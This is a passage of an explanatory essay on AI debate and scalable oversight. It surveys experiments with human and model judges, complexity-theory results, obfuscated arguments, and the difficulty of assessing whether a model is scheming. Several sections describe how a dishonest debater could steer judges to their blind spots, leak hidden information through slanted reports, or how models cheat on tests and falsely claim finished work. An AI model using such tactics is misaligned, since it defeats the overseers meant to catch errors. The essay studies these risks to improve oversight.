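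Participants first said what they believed about the topic in general, for example whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept the numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs roughly equal. Each person then chose between two specific statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Both debaters were Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of at most 100 words. In the consultancy group, participants questioned a single Opus 4.5 instead.

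Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen of them switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 switching to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. The consultant nevertheless raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than the debates did (58 to 68).

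Random guessing between two statements gets 50%. With 92 people, the margin of error around 57.6% is about ten points either way, so this score alone does not show that they could do better than guessing. Part of the 16-point gain also came from an unusually low starting score, since the other four groups began between 50% and 52%. Two of those groups also read a debate on their statements and gave a verdict before discussing it with anyone. With them included, accuracy across 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with a margin of error of about five points on the final figure. Debate very probably helped, but by around ten points instead of sixteen.

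The average also combines two very different groups. In the original debate group, people who started with the right general belief went from 61.7% to 70.2%, and people who started with the wrong one went from 20.0% to 44.4%. The second group improved much more but still did worse than chance. The overall figure depends on the researchers' even mix of the two groups. At the same final rates, a group in which four out of five people started with the right belief would score 65%, and a group in which everyone started with the wrong one would score 44%. The transport manager doesn't know whether her general beliefs about old steel bridges are right, so she can't tell which group's results apply to her.

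Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, got about 85% of the questions right without any help, so anyone who had accepted its answers would have easily beaten the debate group. Judges in a debate with assigned sides can't defer to the strong model in this way, because they never learn its own opinion. This is deliberate, since overseers may one day face a model whose opinion they can't trust. The result measures how well judges can find the right answer from the arguments alone. In the simple model above, 57.6% corresponds to a d of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

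Participants also could not check what the debaters said, because the researchers told them not to look anything up. The debater with the false statement was free to construct evidence for it. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialist verified them.

### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people hold stronger opinions than on mirror-image molecules. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones, to judge 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was about whether homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It could cite reference sources, and the judges could ask it questions.

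Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. The difference between the two protocols was large for people with mainstream views, because consultancy lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. Sceptics improved under both protocols, and debate's 4.7-point advantage for them could easily be due to chance.

In the consultancy records, true arguments persuaded people more often than false ones. When the consultant correctly argued against a person's wrong answer, the person gave it up 75% of the time. When the consultant incorrectly argued against a right answer, the person gave it up 51% of the time. But people had more right answers than wrong ones, so of the 133 times someone gave in to a consultant who contradicted them, 71 were changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

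Debate also gave people a better sense of when they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a person states and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. People scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a consultancy. Someone who answers "50%" every time scores 0.25, so people's stated confidence was slightly more informative than that after a debate and less informative after a consultancy.

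The same experiment used GPT-4o to simulate human judges by giving it the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of real participants. These simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters had information about whom they were addressing, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. Rahman and colleagues see potential here for supervising frontier models, but the judge and debaters were copies of GPT-4o and so had roughly the same knowledge. The simulated judges also agreed with the individuals they imitated on only 66% of claims, where chance would give 50%, so they are poor evidence of what those people would have decided. When Carro and colleagues gave their model judges beliefs in a similar way, the judges were about as accurate as humans.

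### Models as judges

Developers who want millions of verdicts will use models as judges, and debate does not reliably help them. Carro and colleagues gave eight models the same task as their human participants. These are the scores of judges that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
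| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate, and the assistant arguing for the wrong answer had many chances to talk them out of a correct one. The paper's title is somewhat too sweeping, because some models did improve.

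The small models failed a basic test of stability because their verdicts depended heavily on which argument came first, even though the arguments were the same in both orders. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect when the researchers tested it under instructions to hold a particular belief.

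*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* comes closer to explaining when debate helps. Its judges saw everything the debaters saw. A strong model proposed a solution to one of 976 programming problems or 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. A critic then decided whether the solution was right and argued accordingly, and a weaker model judged. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the proposer.

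The researchers scored verdicts by macro-F1. For each class of answer, right and wrong, F1 combines the share of answers in that class that the judge identifies with the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that are correct. Macro-F1 averages the two classes, so a judge who accepts every answer scores badly. If the model is right 65% of the time, that judge has 65% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 39%.

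Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no detectable difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked less when they had a critic. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own verification in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it summarised the critic's opinion as evidence.

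The experiment complicates Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Every debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including in the two pairings where debate had no effect. Debate's effect depended on whether the critic could check solutions better than the judge.

The most encouraging case for a judge without expertise is Gemini 3 Flash, which could solve only one puzzle in eight alone but judged Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions much better with a critic's help. The critic can propose a different rule or point to a square in the grid that doesn't fit, and the judge can check this against the grid even if it couldn't have found the rule itself. On the programming problems, the critic can supply an input on which the program fails. Both are again bounded checks. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions, with hardly any increase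 in mistaken rejections. The bridge manager needs this kind of help from an opponent.

The back-and-forth argument made no measurable difference. Judges who read only the opening statements gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who also read the rebuttals. An opponent may not have to argue at all. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 120 people in which a second model that only warned users of manipulation cut a misleading adviser's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%. It also lowered the success rate of honest advisers by 8.6 points.

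In all three successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so the developer could have used the critic's verdict without a judge and lost almost no accuracy. A judge is still worth keeping because a critic might sometimes be dishonest, but these critics argued for what they believed, so the experiment didn't test how well judges can check a dishonest critic. The explanation also rests on only five pairings, and the successful ones involved the most capable models, which may be why they succeeded.

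### Adding more judges

Several judges who are each slightly better than chance might be much more accurate together. If three independent judges are each right with probability r, their majority is right with probability r²(3 − 2r). At 58.6%, the accuracy of the combined human groups, this gives about 63%. At 44%, the accuracy of people with the wrong general belief, it gives 41%, because majority voting favors whichever answer each judge is more likely to choose.

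Carro and colleagues tested group verdicts by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. Majority verdicts rose from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it. When confident people's votes counted for more, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The latter was the highest final accuracy for human judges in the study, but it represents only two more correct groups than the unweighted vote. Weighting by confidence makes sense here because people who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall. But the researchers formed the groups only after the experiment, and nobody has yet repeated the result with new people.

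Letting judges talk to each other did not make them more accurate. In small chat groups, they were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% after discussing it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

The researchers told some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the true general belief and others the false one, then had them deliberate in panels of three and seven. Copies in the minority often gave way, and correct minorities did so more often than mistaken ones. In panels of three, a correct minority abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a mistaken minority adopted it 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The correct minorities had also been more confident than the mistaken ones. If this pattern is real, it contradicts the assumption behind debate, since both sides had the same ability and the same time to speak.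 However, the difference was not significant after correcting for multiple tests, and the copies were partly acting out beliefs that a prompt had given them.

In panels that mixed different models, mistaken minorities changed their minds more often than correct ones, and deliberation raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different demographic personas, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of mixing personas. Requiring uniform panels to reach a consensus was the worst procedure and lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference under any procedure.

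### What the judge takes away

If reading a debate gave judges expertise, they would also do better on the next case. One of the five human experiments came close to testing this. Eighty-nine people judged one pair of statements, read a debate about it, and then judged a different pair on the same topic, which the debate had not discussed. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, and Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions.

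Their statistics don't support this. After correction for multiple tests, the comparison with chance has a p-value of 1.0, and the 95% interval for the final score runs from 49% to 67%. The correction is strict and the group was small, so the test could have missed a benefit that did carry over. The researchers also point out that people did about as well on the new pair as others did on a pair they had seen debated. But the interval for that difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so the experiment could have missed a loss of most or all of the benefit.

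Even a clear result would not have shown that people had become better at weighing evidence, because all the false statements on a topic share a premise, for instance that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Someone who learns from one debate that Concorde carried passengers can use this fact to reject the next false statement without being any better at weighing evidence about aviation policy.

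Where debate clearly helped, the debaters had supplied specific evidence, such as a passage from a hidden story, a citation to a journal article, an input that crashes a program or a square that breaks a rule. The judge could understand this evidence and often check it. Where judges already had the same material and lacked only the ability to use it, as on many of the tasks that Kenton and colleagues added, the gains were small or absent. The puzzles are an important exception, and they suggest that a judge can manage with much less skill than the debaters if each objection comes with a check she can do. Debate can therefore give an evaluator the results of someone else's expertise, but there is little sign so far that it makes her more expert herself.

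The manager also has to know what a successful check proves. She opens the inspection report and finds that nobody examined the girders, as the third model claimed. The second model concedes this but replies that the new buses would put hardly any extra load on them. The two models would then have to argue about whether that is true, which is another engineering question.

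## Reducing a hard question to checks a non-expert can make

The two models can keep dividing an engineering question until one small point remains that the transport manager can settle herself. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes this as the general idea behind scalable oversight, which tries to reduce hard problems to easier ones where human judgement is reliable.

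### Following one disputed point

The second model has said that the new buses would put hardly any extra load on the girders. Suppose the protocol requires it to support this with a few subclaims:

- A full new bus weighs only one tonne more than the lorries that already use the bridge.
- There are never more than two buses on the same span.
- The deck spreads the weight of each bus over at least three girders.

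The third model can dispute any of these subclaims, or it can object that the claim would not follow even if all of them were true. It disputes the number of buses. The second model must support that subclaim with two smaller ones, that no more than two buses are ever scheduled to cross at the same time and that traffic never queues on the bridge. The third model disputes the first of these, citing ten past eight on weekdays as a counterexample. The manager checks her own timetable and finds three buses due to cross within a minute of each other.

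She has settled the dispute without using any engineering knowledge. The second model's argument has failed, although the bridge may still be strong enough for some other reason. If the timetable had shown only two buses, the third model would have lost. She would then have accepted a subclaim about how decks spread weight without examining it, reasoning that the third model would have disputed it if it were false.

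If every claim splits into four subclaims and the argument is five levels deep, there are 1,024 subclaims at the bottom, but the non-expert has to settle only one. The method works only if the third model can find a false subclaim whenever there is one, and if the non-expert judges the final subclaim correctly.

### The debate theorem and its judge

Irving and colleagues formalized this idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Their judge is a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They proved that if two perfect debaters argue before it, this judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way. Some of these problems seem to take exponentially long to solve, which is too long for the judge to solve them alone.

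Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) sketch the proof in *Debate is efficient with your time*. Suppose a debater claims that a program answers "yes" after about a trillion steps. The debater must write down what the program's memory contains halfway through. This splits the claim into two smaller ones, that the program gets from the start to the halfway state in half a trillion steps, and that it gets from there to "yes" in another half a trillion. If the original claim is false, at least one of these is false, and the opponent picks a false one. The debater then writes down the state in the middle of that half, and so on. After 40 rounds they are arguing about a single step, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. The judge checks whether the program's rules allow the change in memory at that step.

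If a single adviser gave the same judge a written proof, the judge could decide only problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a smaller class than PSPACE. Debate can decide harder problems if the debaters can cross-examine each other. Each debater can question a separate copy of its opponent that has not seen the rest of the argument, so the opponent can't adapt its answers to what came later. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long.

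The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistake at the last step. A program's rules determine exactly what its memory must contain next, but hardly any step in a structural assessment has a rule like that. *AI safety via debate* itself acknowledges that sophisticated arguments will depend on concepts the judge doesn't understand. If a concept comes with a mechanical procedure, she can still check that the debaters followed it. But people often reason with concepts they can't formalise, and the theorem may not hold for those.

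In early experiments, the judge sometimes failed at the last step. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues read twelve debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong side. In eleven of them the judge made a logical error, often even though the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. They also read twelve failed debates about common misconceptions. In six, the dishonest debater interpreted an ambiguous question to suit its answer, which cannot happen when the question is whether a theorem about programs is true.

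Newer judges are better but can still fail on harder questions. Zhang and colleagues report tests in which Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged the answers of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of the right first answers without a revision and only 15% of the wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, it accepted 25% of the right ones and 32% of the wrong ones, so it no longer accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, even though the rules were the same. On the same exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging answers from GPT-5.5, accepted 73% of the right ones and 37% of the wrong ones.

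### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters don't have unlimited computing power, so they can't always find the false half of a claim. In 2020, Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater could exploit this with what she called obfuscated arguments. UK AISI defines the problem as a strategy that prevents an honest system from efficiently pointing out a dishonest system's mistakes.

Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is actually the product of two 300-digit primes. The debater divides the claim into a billion subclaims, each stating that the number has no factor in a particular range. The opponent can run a fast test that proves the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. The opponent therefore knows that at least one subclaim is false but not which, and the dishonest debater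 needn't know either. If the opponent picks a subclaim at random, it will almost certainly pick a true one and lose.

In this example, the opponent could win by showing the judge the fast test. In a dispute about a bridge or a research plan, there may be no such test, and the opponent may have only strong grounds for doubting the conclusion. If nobody can point to an error in a long argument, it looks to the judge like a long sound one. If she accepts such arguments, she will accept the obfuscated ones, and if she rejects them, she will reject many sound ones.

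Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, still divides the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim and doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover must then choose an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

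Suppose an argument has a hundred steps, all of which must hold, and one contains a flaw that neither model can find. The estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being right. The prover can't show that any of these estimates is wrong, because it can't locate the flaw. If the judge treats the steps as independent and multiplies the estimates, she gets only a 37% chance that the whole argument is right, so she has no reason to accept it.

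The guarantee holds only for stable arguments, meaning those where small errors in the estimates make little difference to the conclusion. In the same hundred-step argument, even if every step is true, a dishonest estimator can call each one 99% likely, and the honest prover would have to convince the judge that some step is certain instead of nearly certain. An honest prover therefore needs a sturdier argument, such as one with several lines of evidence that are each sufficient. It isn't known how many true claims in engineering or science have such an argument. When one exists, the honest model needs only about as much computing power as the dishonest one, whereas earlier protocols of this kind could require the honest model to solve a problem that no computer can solve in practice.

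### How many judgements a debate takes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues study how little of a debate the judge can read and still decide correctly. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect in the question and the debaters' messages combined.

Their basic protocol uses a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that each combine two bits into one. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. Her opponent, Bob, then either accepts her computation or points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's value for that gate and her values for its two inputs. In a circuit of a million gates, the pointer takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 in all. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits.

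The same method applies to judging a debate, with Alice carrying out the judge's own computation and Bob pointing to an error in it. This shows that any question a debate of reasonable length can decide can be decided with a number of queries that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. No protocol can do much better. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must inspect at least log₂(n) bits. Letting her choose the bits at random and be wrong a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

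Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge needs only around 20 queries for a question a million bits long. That is the minimum, since log₂ of a million is about 20. If judging the debate required a circuit of 10¹⁸ gates, their protocol would need 63 queries. This is very little reading for such a large computation, but mistakes matter more when the judge reads so little. A judge who reads each of 23 bits correctly with an independent probability of 99% gets all of them right only 79% of the time. The paper assumes that the judge makes no mistakes, and it leaves open whether debates between actual language models would need as few queries as the theory predicts.

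Reading a bit is also much easier than most judgements people have to make. If the final point in dispute is whether an experiment is relevant to a conclusion, different people will give different answers, and the same person may answer differently next week. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes in detail an earlier protocol for such cases, which treats each human answer as a random draw. The debaters argue about how often people would say yes, and the judge settles a dispute by collecting answers.

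The number of answers depends on K, which measures how much small changes in human judgements affect the final result. When K is 1, the judge must detect an error of one part in 600 in a debater's estimate, which takes about 20 million independent answers under the protocol. The proof behind that figure wasn't optimized to keep the number small, but even an ordinary poll would need about 90,000 answers to bring its standard error down to one part in 600. Reducing a question to a single human judgement therefore saves a lot of work only if people largely agree on the answer or the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact share of people who give each answer.

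### When the person makes the check wrongly

A judge can also decide every problem in PSPACE with no opponent, by questioning a single untrusted adviser and choosing some of the questions at random. Complexity theorists have known this since the early 1990s and call the exchange an interactive proof. Zhang and colleagues adapt it to a human judge who sometimes makes mistakes, with a language model as the adviser.

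In their protocol, a model defends a fixed claim while a person makes a series of small checks. She rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed. How much a passed check counts as evidence depends on f, the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c, the lowest chance that she does a check correctly. The probability that she does a check correctly and it exposes a false claim is at least c(1 − f). Even in the worst case, where a false claim passes every check she does incorrectly, it passes any given check with a probability of at most 1 − c(1 − f).

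For matrix multiplication, f can be derived mathematically. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). A model claims that their product C has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 9). To check this without computing the full product, the person picks a random vector t of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and the result by A, and compares this with C times t. For t = (1, 0), both sides give (4, 10), so the claim passes. For t = (0, 1), A and B give (4, 8) but C gives (4, 9), so the claim is false. Two of the four possible vectors expose the error. Rusins Freivalds showed in 1977 that a random vector exposes a wrong product at least half the time for matrices of any size, so f is 1/2.

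Suppose the person wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, and the model always supplies what she asks for. The number of checks she needs, and what happens to true claims, then depend on how reliably she works:

| Checks she carries out correctly (c) | Passed checks needed | Chance of accepting a false claim, at most | Chance of accepting a true claim, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 | 3.3% | 95% |
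| 90% | 6 | 2.8% | 53% |
| 80% | 6 | 4.7% | 26% |

A less careful person can still reject false claims, but she may also reject true ones, because a single mistake may end the review. More checks improve the third column of the table and worsen the fourth.

Zhang and colleagues also compare five random checks with direct multiplication of two 20-by-20 matrices, given the same total effort. Under their assumptions about fatigue and difficulty, a person multiplies correctly 93.8% of the time, so a false product could pass up to 6.2% of the time, which is above the 5% target that the five checks meet. But the assumptions are only illustrative, and the advantage disappears if direct multiplication is half as demanding as they suppose.

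Small checks do much worse on the conference schedule that Zhang and colleagues use as their main example. The schedule must meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. If only one is violated and the organiser checks one at random, she has a 1% chance of picking it. With c at 90%, she needs 332 passed checks to reach the 5% target, and she would almost certainly make a mistake in at least one of them. Checking every requirement once would be quicker. A random vector works well because an error anywhere in the product affects half of all vectors, whereas a conflict in the schedule affects only one item on the list. Most of what the transport manager can check in the bridge assessment is like the schedule in this respect.

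Both rates must also hold after every possible conversation, because the model's answers influence how the conversation goes. Suppose a user study finds that the person carries out checks correctly 90% of the time on average, but doesn't reveal that the rate is 95% after most conversations and 45% after the one in ten that are long and hard to follow. A model defending a false claim could make every conversation long and hard to follow, even with accurate answers. With f at 1/2, requiring six passed checks would then let through up to 22% of false claims instead of 2.8%.

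The choice of checks needs the same protection. If the organiser chooses what to check based on the conversation, the model can steer her away from the conflict. In the protocol, she therefore writes the list of requirements before the conversation starts and draws a fixed share of her checks from it at random. If that share is one in five, she needs 1,663 passed checks instead of 332, because the checks she chooses on suspicion don't count under the theory.

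Nobody has measured c for people in this situation, and the tests with Haiku can't supply it because no person took part in them. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue more generally in *AI alignment is a human problem* that alignment depends on human judgements whose cognitive and social properties researchers have hardly examined. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judges caught some invalid arguments, but their judgements of single steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

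### Errors that a debater can aim for

So far the person's mistakes have been random, with a known maximum rate, but people also make the same mistakes repeatedly. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, suggests thinking of it as a shortcut through an enormous computation in which people would evaluate every branch of the argument. In an online comment, he separates two questions: whether the full computation would give safe results despite human error, and whether training models to debate leads to the same results. If people are systematically biased, the full computation may fail, and a debate that perfectly reproduced its results would then be wrong too.

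According to the summary in Carro and colleagues, a second 2026 paper by Voudouris and colleagues shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of small points and always wrong about the other 5%. If a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards any of twenty unrelated points, there is a 64% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them. The opponent also influences where the argument goes, so the dishonest debater won't always reach a point the judge gets wrong. But the judge's average accuracy is still a poor guide to her accuracy on points that a skilled dishonest debater has selected.

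Voudouris and colleagues argue that juries might help if their members are diverse. If five judges are each wrong about 5% of points and their blind spots are unrelated, a majority is wrong about only 0.12% of points. The chance of an error on at least one of the twenty reachable points then falls from 64% for a single judge to about 2% for the majority. If all five have the same blind spot, the majority is wrong as often as a single judge. Panels of copies of one model are likely to be close to this second case. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) looks for shared errors in people by adding rhetorical strategies to one side of debates with known answers and examining whether human judges then favour that side.

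A debate can also mislead a judge who reaches the right verdict. Holland and colleagues point out that there are usually many honest ways to win. A debater can choose which true statements to make, how to frame them and in what order, and it can use these choices to serve its own purpose. For example, the third model might prove that the bridge can't carry the buses while citing only faults left by one contractor. Every statement is true and the verdict is correct, but the manager comes away convinced that the city should never hire that contractor again.

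In one mathematical version of debate, a debater must report many probabilities and wins as long as each report is accurate enough. The debater can shade all its reports slightly upwards or slightly downwards, depending on a hidden fact unrelated to the question. A single report reveals almost nothing about that fact, just as one toss can't show whether a coin lands heads 51% or 49% of the time. After ten thousand tosses, counting heads identifies the right coin about 98% of the time. Similarly, the reports together reveal more about the hidden fact as the number of rounds grows, even though each stays within the permitted margin.

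Holland and colleagues measure how much a transcript reveals about the hidden fact, so they have not shown that it would change what a human reader believes. As a partial remedy, they have the opponent compare reports over several rounds and object if the reports consistently lean in one direction, which makes more work for the judge. In the contractor example, this would mean checking how the facts were selected as well as whether they are true, and someone who doesn't know the other facts can't check the selection.

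### Combining the answers in automated alignment research

Even when every small question is answered correctly, somebody has to combine the answers into a verdict. In the timetable debate, this was simple because one false subclaim was enough to defeat the argument. *AI safety via debate* suggests that a debater can summarise many lines of evidence and let its opponent challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the evidence can be combined by a simple operation such as addition, but it isn't clear whether it works in general.

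The problem matters most for plans to have AI systems do alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes plans in which each generation of AI agents helps investigate whether the next is safe. This work produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys that model, and it joins the work on its successor. The paper argues that the assessment could be badly wrong without anyone noticing, even if the agents are not sabotaging the research.

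The argument starts from tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Developers can't put a model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they study substitutes, such as its answers to honesty tests or the behaviour of smaller models that researchers have deliberately misaligned. Somebody then has to judge how much a good result on a substitute shows about the original model.

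Human scientists also make such judgements badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the ether. Experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 eventually changed their minds, and the mistake only delayed progress. In alignment, however, people might discover that an assessment was overconfident only when the harm it was supposed to rule out occurs.

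AI agents may also make mistakes that human reviewers don't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would tip off the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, though a reviewer who noticed it could easily correct it. But models can recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues, so an agent could also tip off the model in ways that no reviewer would check. The paper also cites developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat on the tests in 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished such a task in 29% of cases. These errors are fairly easy to catch because the tasks are known to be impossible.

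The third concern is that errors may be correlated. Suppose ten reviewers, human or AI, each miss half of the flaws in a body of research. If they miss them independently, only about 0.1% of the flaws (0.5¹⁰) get past all ten. But if a tenth of the flaws are of a kind that none of the reviewers can see, at least 10% get through, even though each reviewer can still miss only half overall and so look as good as before. Adding ten more reviewers of the same kind would not catch these flaws. Agents that share weights, training data and training methods are more likely than a group of people to share blind spots, although human researchers share biases too.

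An assessment can be badly wrong even if every study in it is correct, because the studies may depend on the same assumption. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a model is scheming or not, and runs ten tests. A model that isn't scheming passes every test, and a scheming one passes each with a probability of one third. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming from 50% to about 0.002%. But all ten might rely on the assumption that the model can't tell a test from real use. If there is a 10% chance that this assumption is wrong, and a scheming model that recognises tests passes them all, the probability falls only to about 9%. The two results differ only because of a judgement about the shared assumption, which none of the ten tests checks.

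A debater could point out the assumption, and the judge would understand the objection. But the debaters would then have to argue about whether the assumption's chance of being wrong is 10% or one in a million, and that disagreement may not break down into anything the judge can look up. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* concludes that existing oversight protocols have no good solution for combining correlated evidence. The main alternative is to train agents on research that people can judge, which requires predicting how well the training carries over to research they can't judge.

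The main evidence against this pessimism comes from Anthropic's automated researchers in August 2026. Their results could be measured, so nobody had to rely on the agents' own account of how well they had done. Where a good measurement exists, unfamiliar reasoning and fluent reports matter much less, as with mathematical proofs that a computer can check. This supports Carlsmith's plan to automate the experimental part of alignment research first.

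One measurement in alignment research scores methods for training a strong model on a weak model's labels. Suppose the weak model labels data with 60% accuracy, and the strong model would reach 90% if trained on correct labels. If a method gets the strong model to 81% using the weak model's labels, it has recovered 21 of the 30 points, or 70% of the gap. An agent can try thousands of methods and rank them by this score without any human opinion.

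*Automated alignment is harder than you think* does not object to such work and expects agents to do it in the early stages of automation. People must still judge whether an agent has improved the property they care about or only the score. As in sandwiching experiments, computing the score also requires correct labels, so it can't show whether a 70% recovery would carry over to tasks that nobody can label.

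## Information held by organisations and spread among specialists

The second and third models can only argue about what they have read, however finely they divide the bridge question. In the transport manager's city, a contractor replaced two bearings in 1994 and nobody updated the drawings. Neither model can therefore use the replacement to challenge or defend the assessment, even though debate gives each a reason to expose what the other leaves out.

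The manager doesn't understand fatigue cracking, but textbooks explain it, so a model trained on them can explain it to her, and a stronger model will probably explain it better. But a stronger model has no more information about the bearings until somebody writes down what happened and gives it the note. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, makes the same point about programs. A capable model can infer a lot from code, but not a decision that left no trace, such as which approach the team tried and rejected. Even if it infers a decision correctly, it can't detect from the code that the team has since reversed it.

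A model may also fill such a gap with something plausible. If the manager asks how old the bearings are, the second model may answer that they date from the 1960s, because the drawings show them and nothing contradicts the drawings. This answer is clear and has a source, but it is wrong. To doubt it, she would have to know that the city's drawings are out of date, which is also information only the organisation holds.

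Written notes help only while they stay current. Gholinejad examined 452 of the most popular public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that 49% had a file written to brief AI coding agents. In the median file that named locations within its project, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations did not exist, depending on how they were counted. A missing location does not necessarily make an instruction wrong, but small chances of outdated information add up. If a change to a program relies on five recorded facts, and each has an independent 5% chance of being out of date, the chance that at least one is out of date is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

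Large organisations have this problem even when everyone is competent. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, observes that neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system in a large company's codebase. The reviewer then lacks the evidence they need unless the surrounding system records it.

### Facts and permission

The city could recover some of the information the manager lacks. An old invoice might list the new bearings, and the deputy engineer could tell her why the city turned down the last request. Once these facts are found, an intermediary can explain them as well as it explains fatigue.

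The deputy engineer is also the only person allowed to approve a change to the bridge. The manager can learn this too, but knowing it does not give her that authority. An approval she signs would be invalid even if the second model drafted it flawlessly.

Gholinejad argues that an agent does not gain the right to make a decision by predicting its consequences, even if it predicts them more accurately than the engineers can. Making a decision involves trading off costs, risks and obligations, and a project's owners have to answer for the result. Gholinejad labels this an opinion, and organisations do hand some decisions to machines. For example, banks let software approve card payments, but the software has that authority because the banks chose to grant it, not because it is accurate.

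A missing fact makes the manager's verdicts less accurate, and supplying it can improve them. If she lacks authority instead, the buses can't cross even if her verdict on the engineering is accurate.

### Who found the enzyme system?

A dispute in biology shows how much a judgement can depend on information that only certain people hold. On 23 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that agents running its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that the company's scientists gave only high-level direction. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

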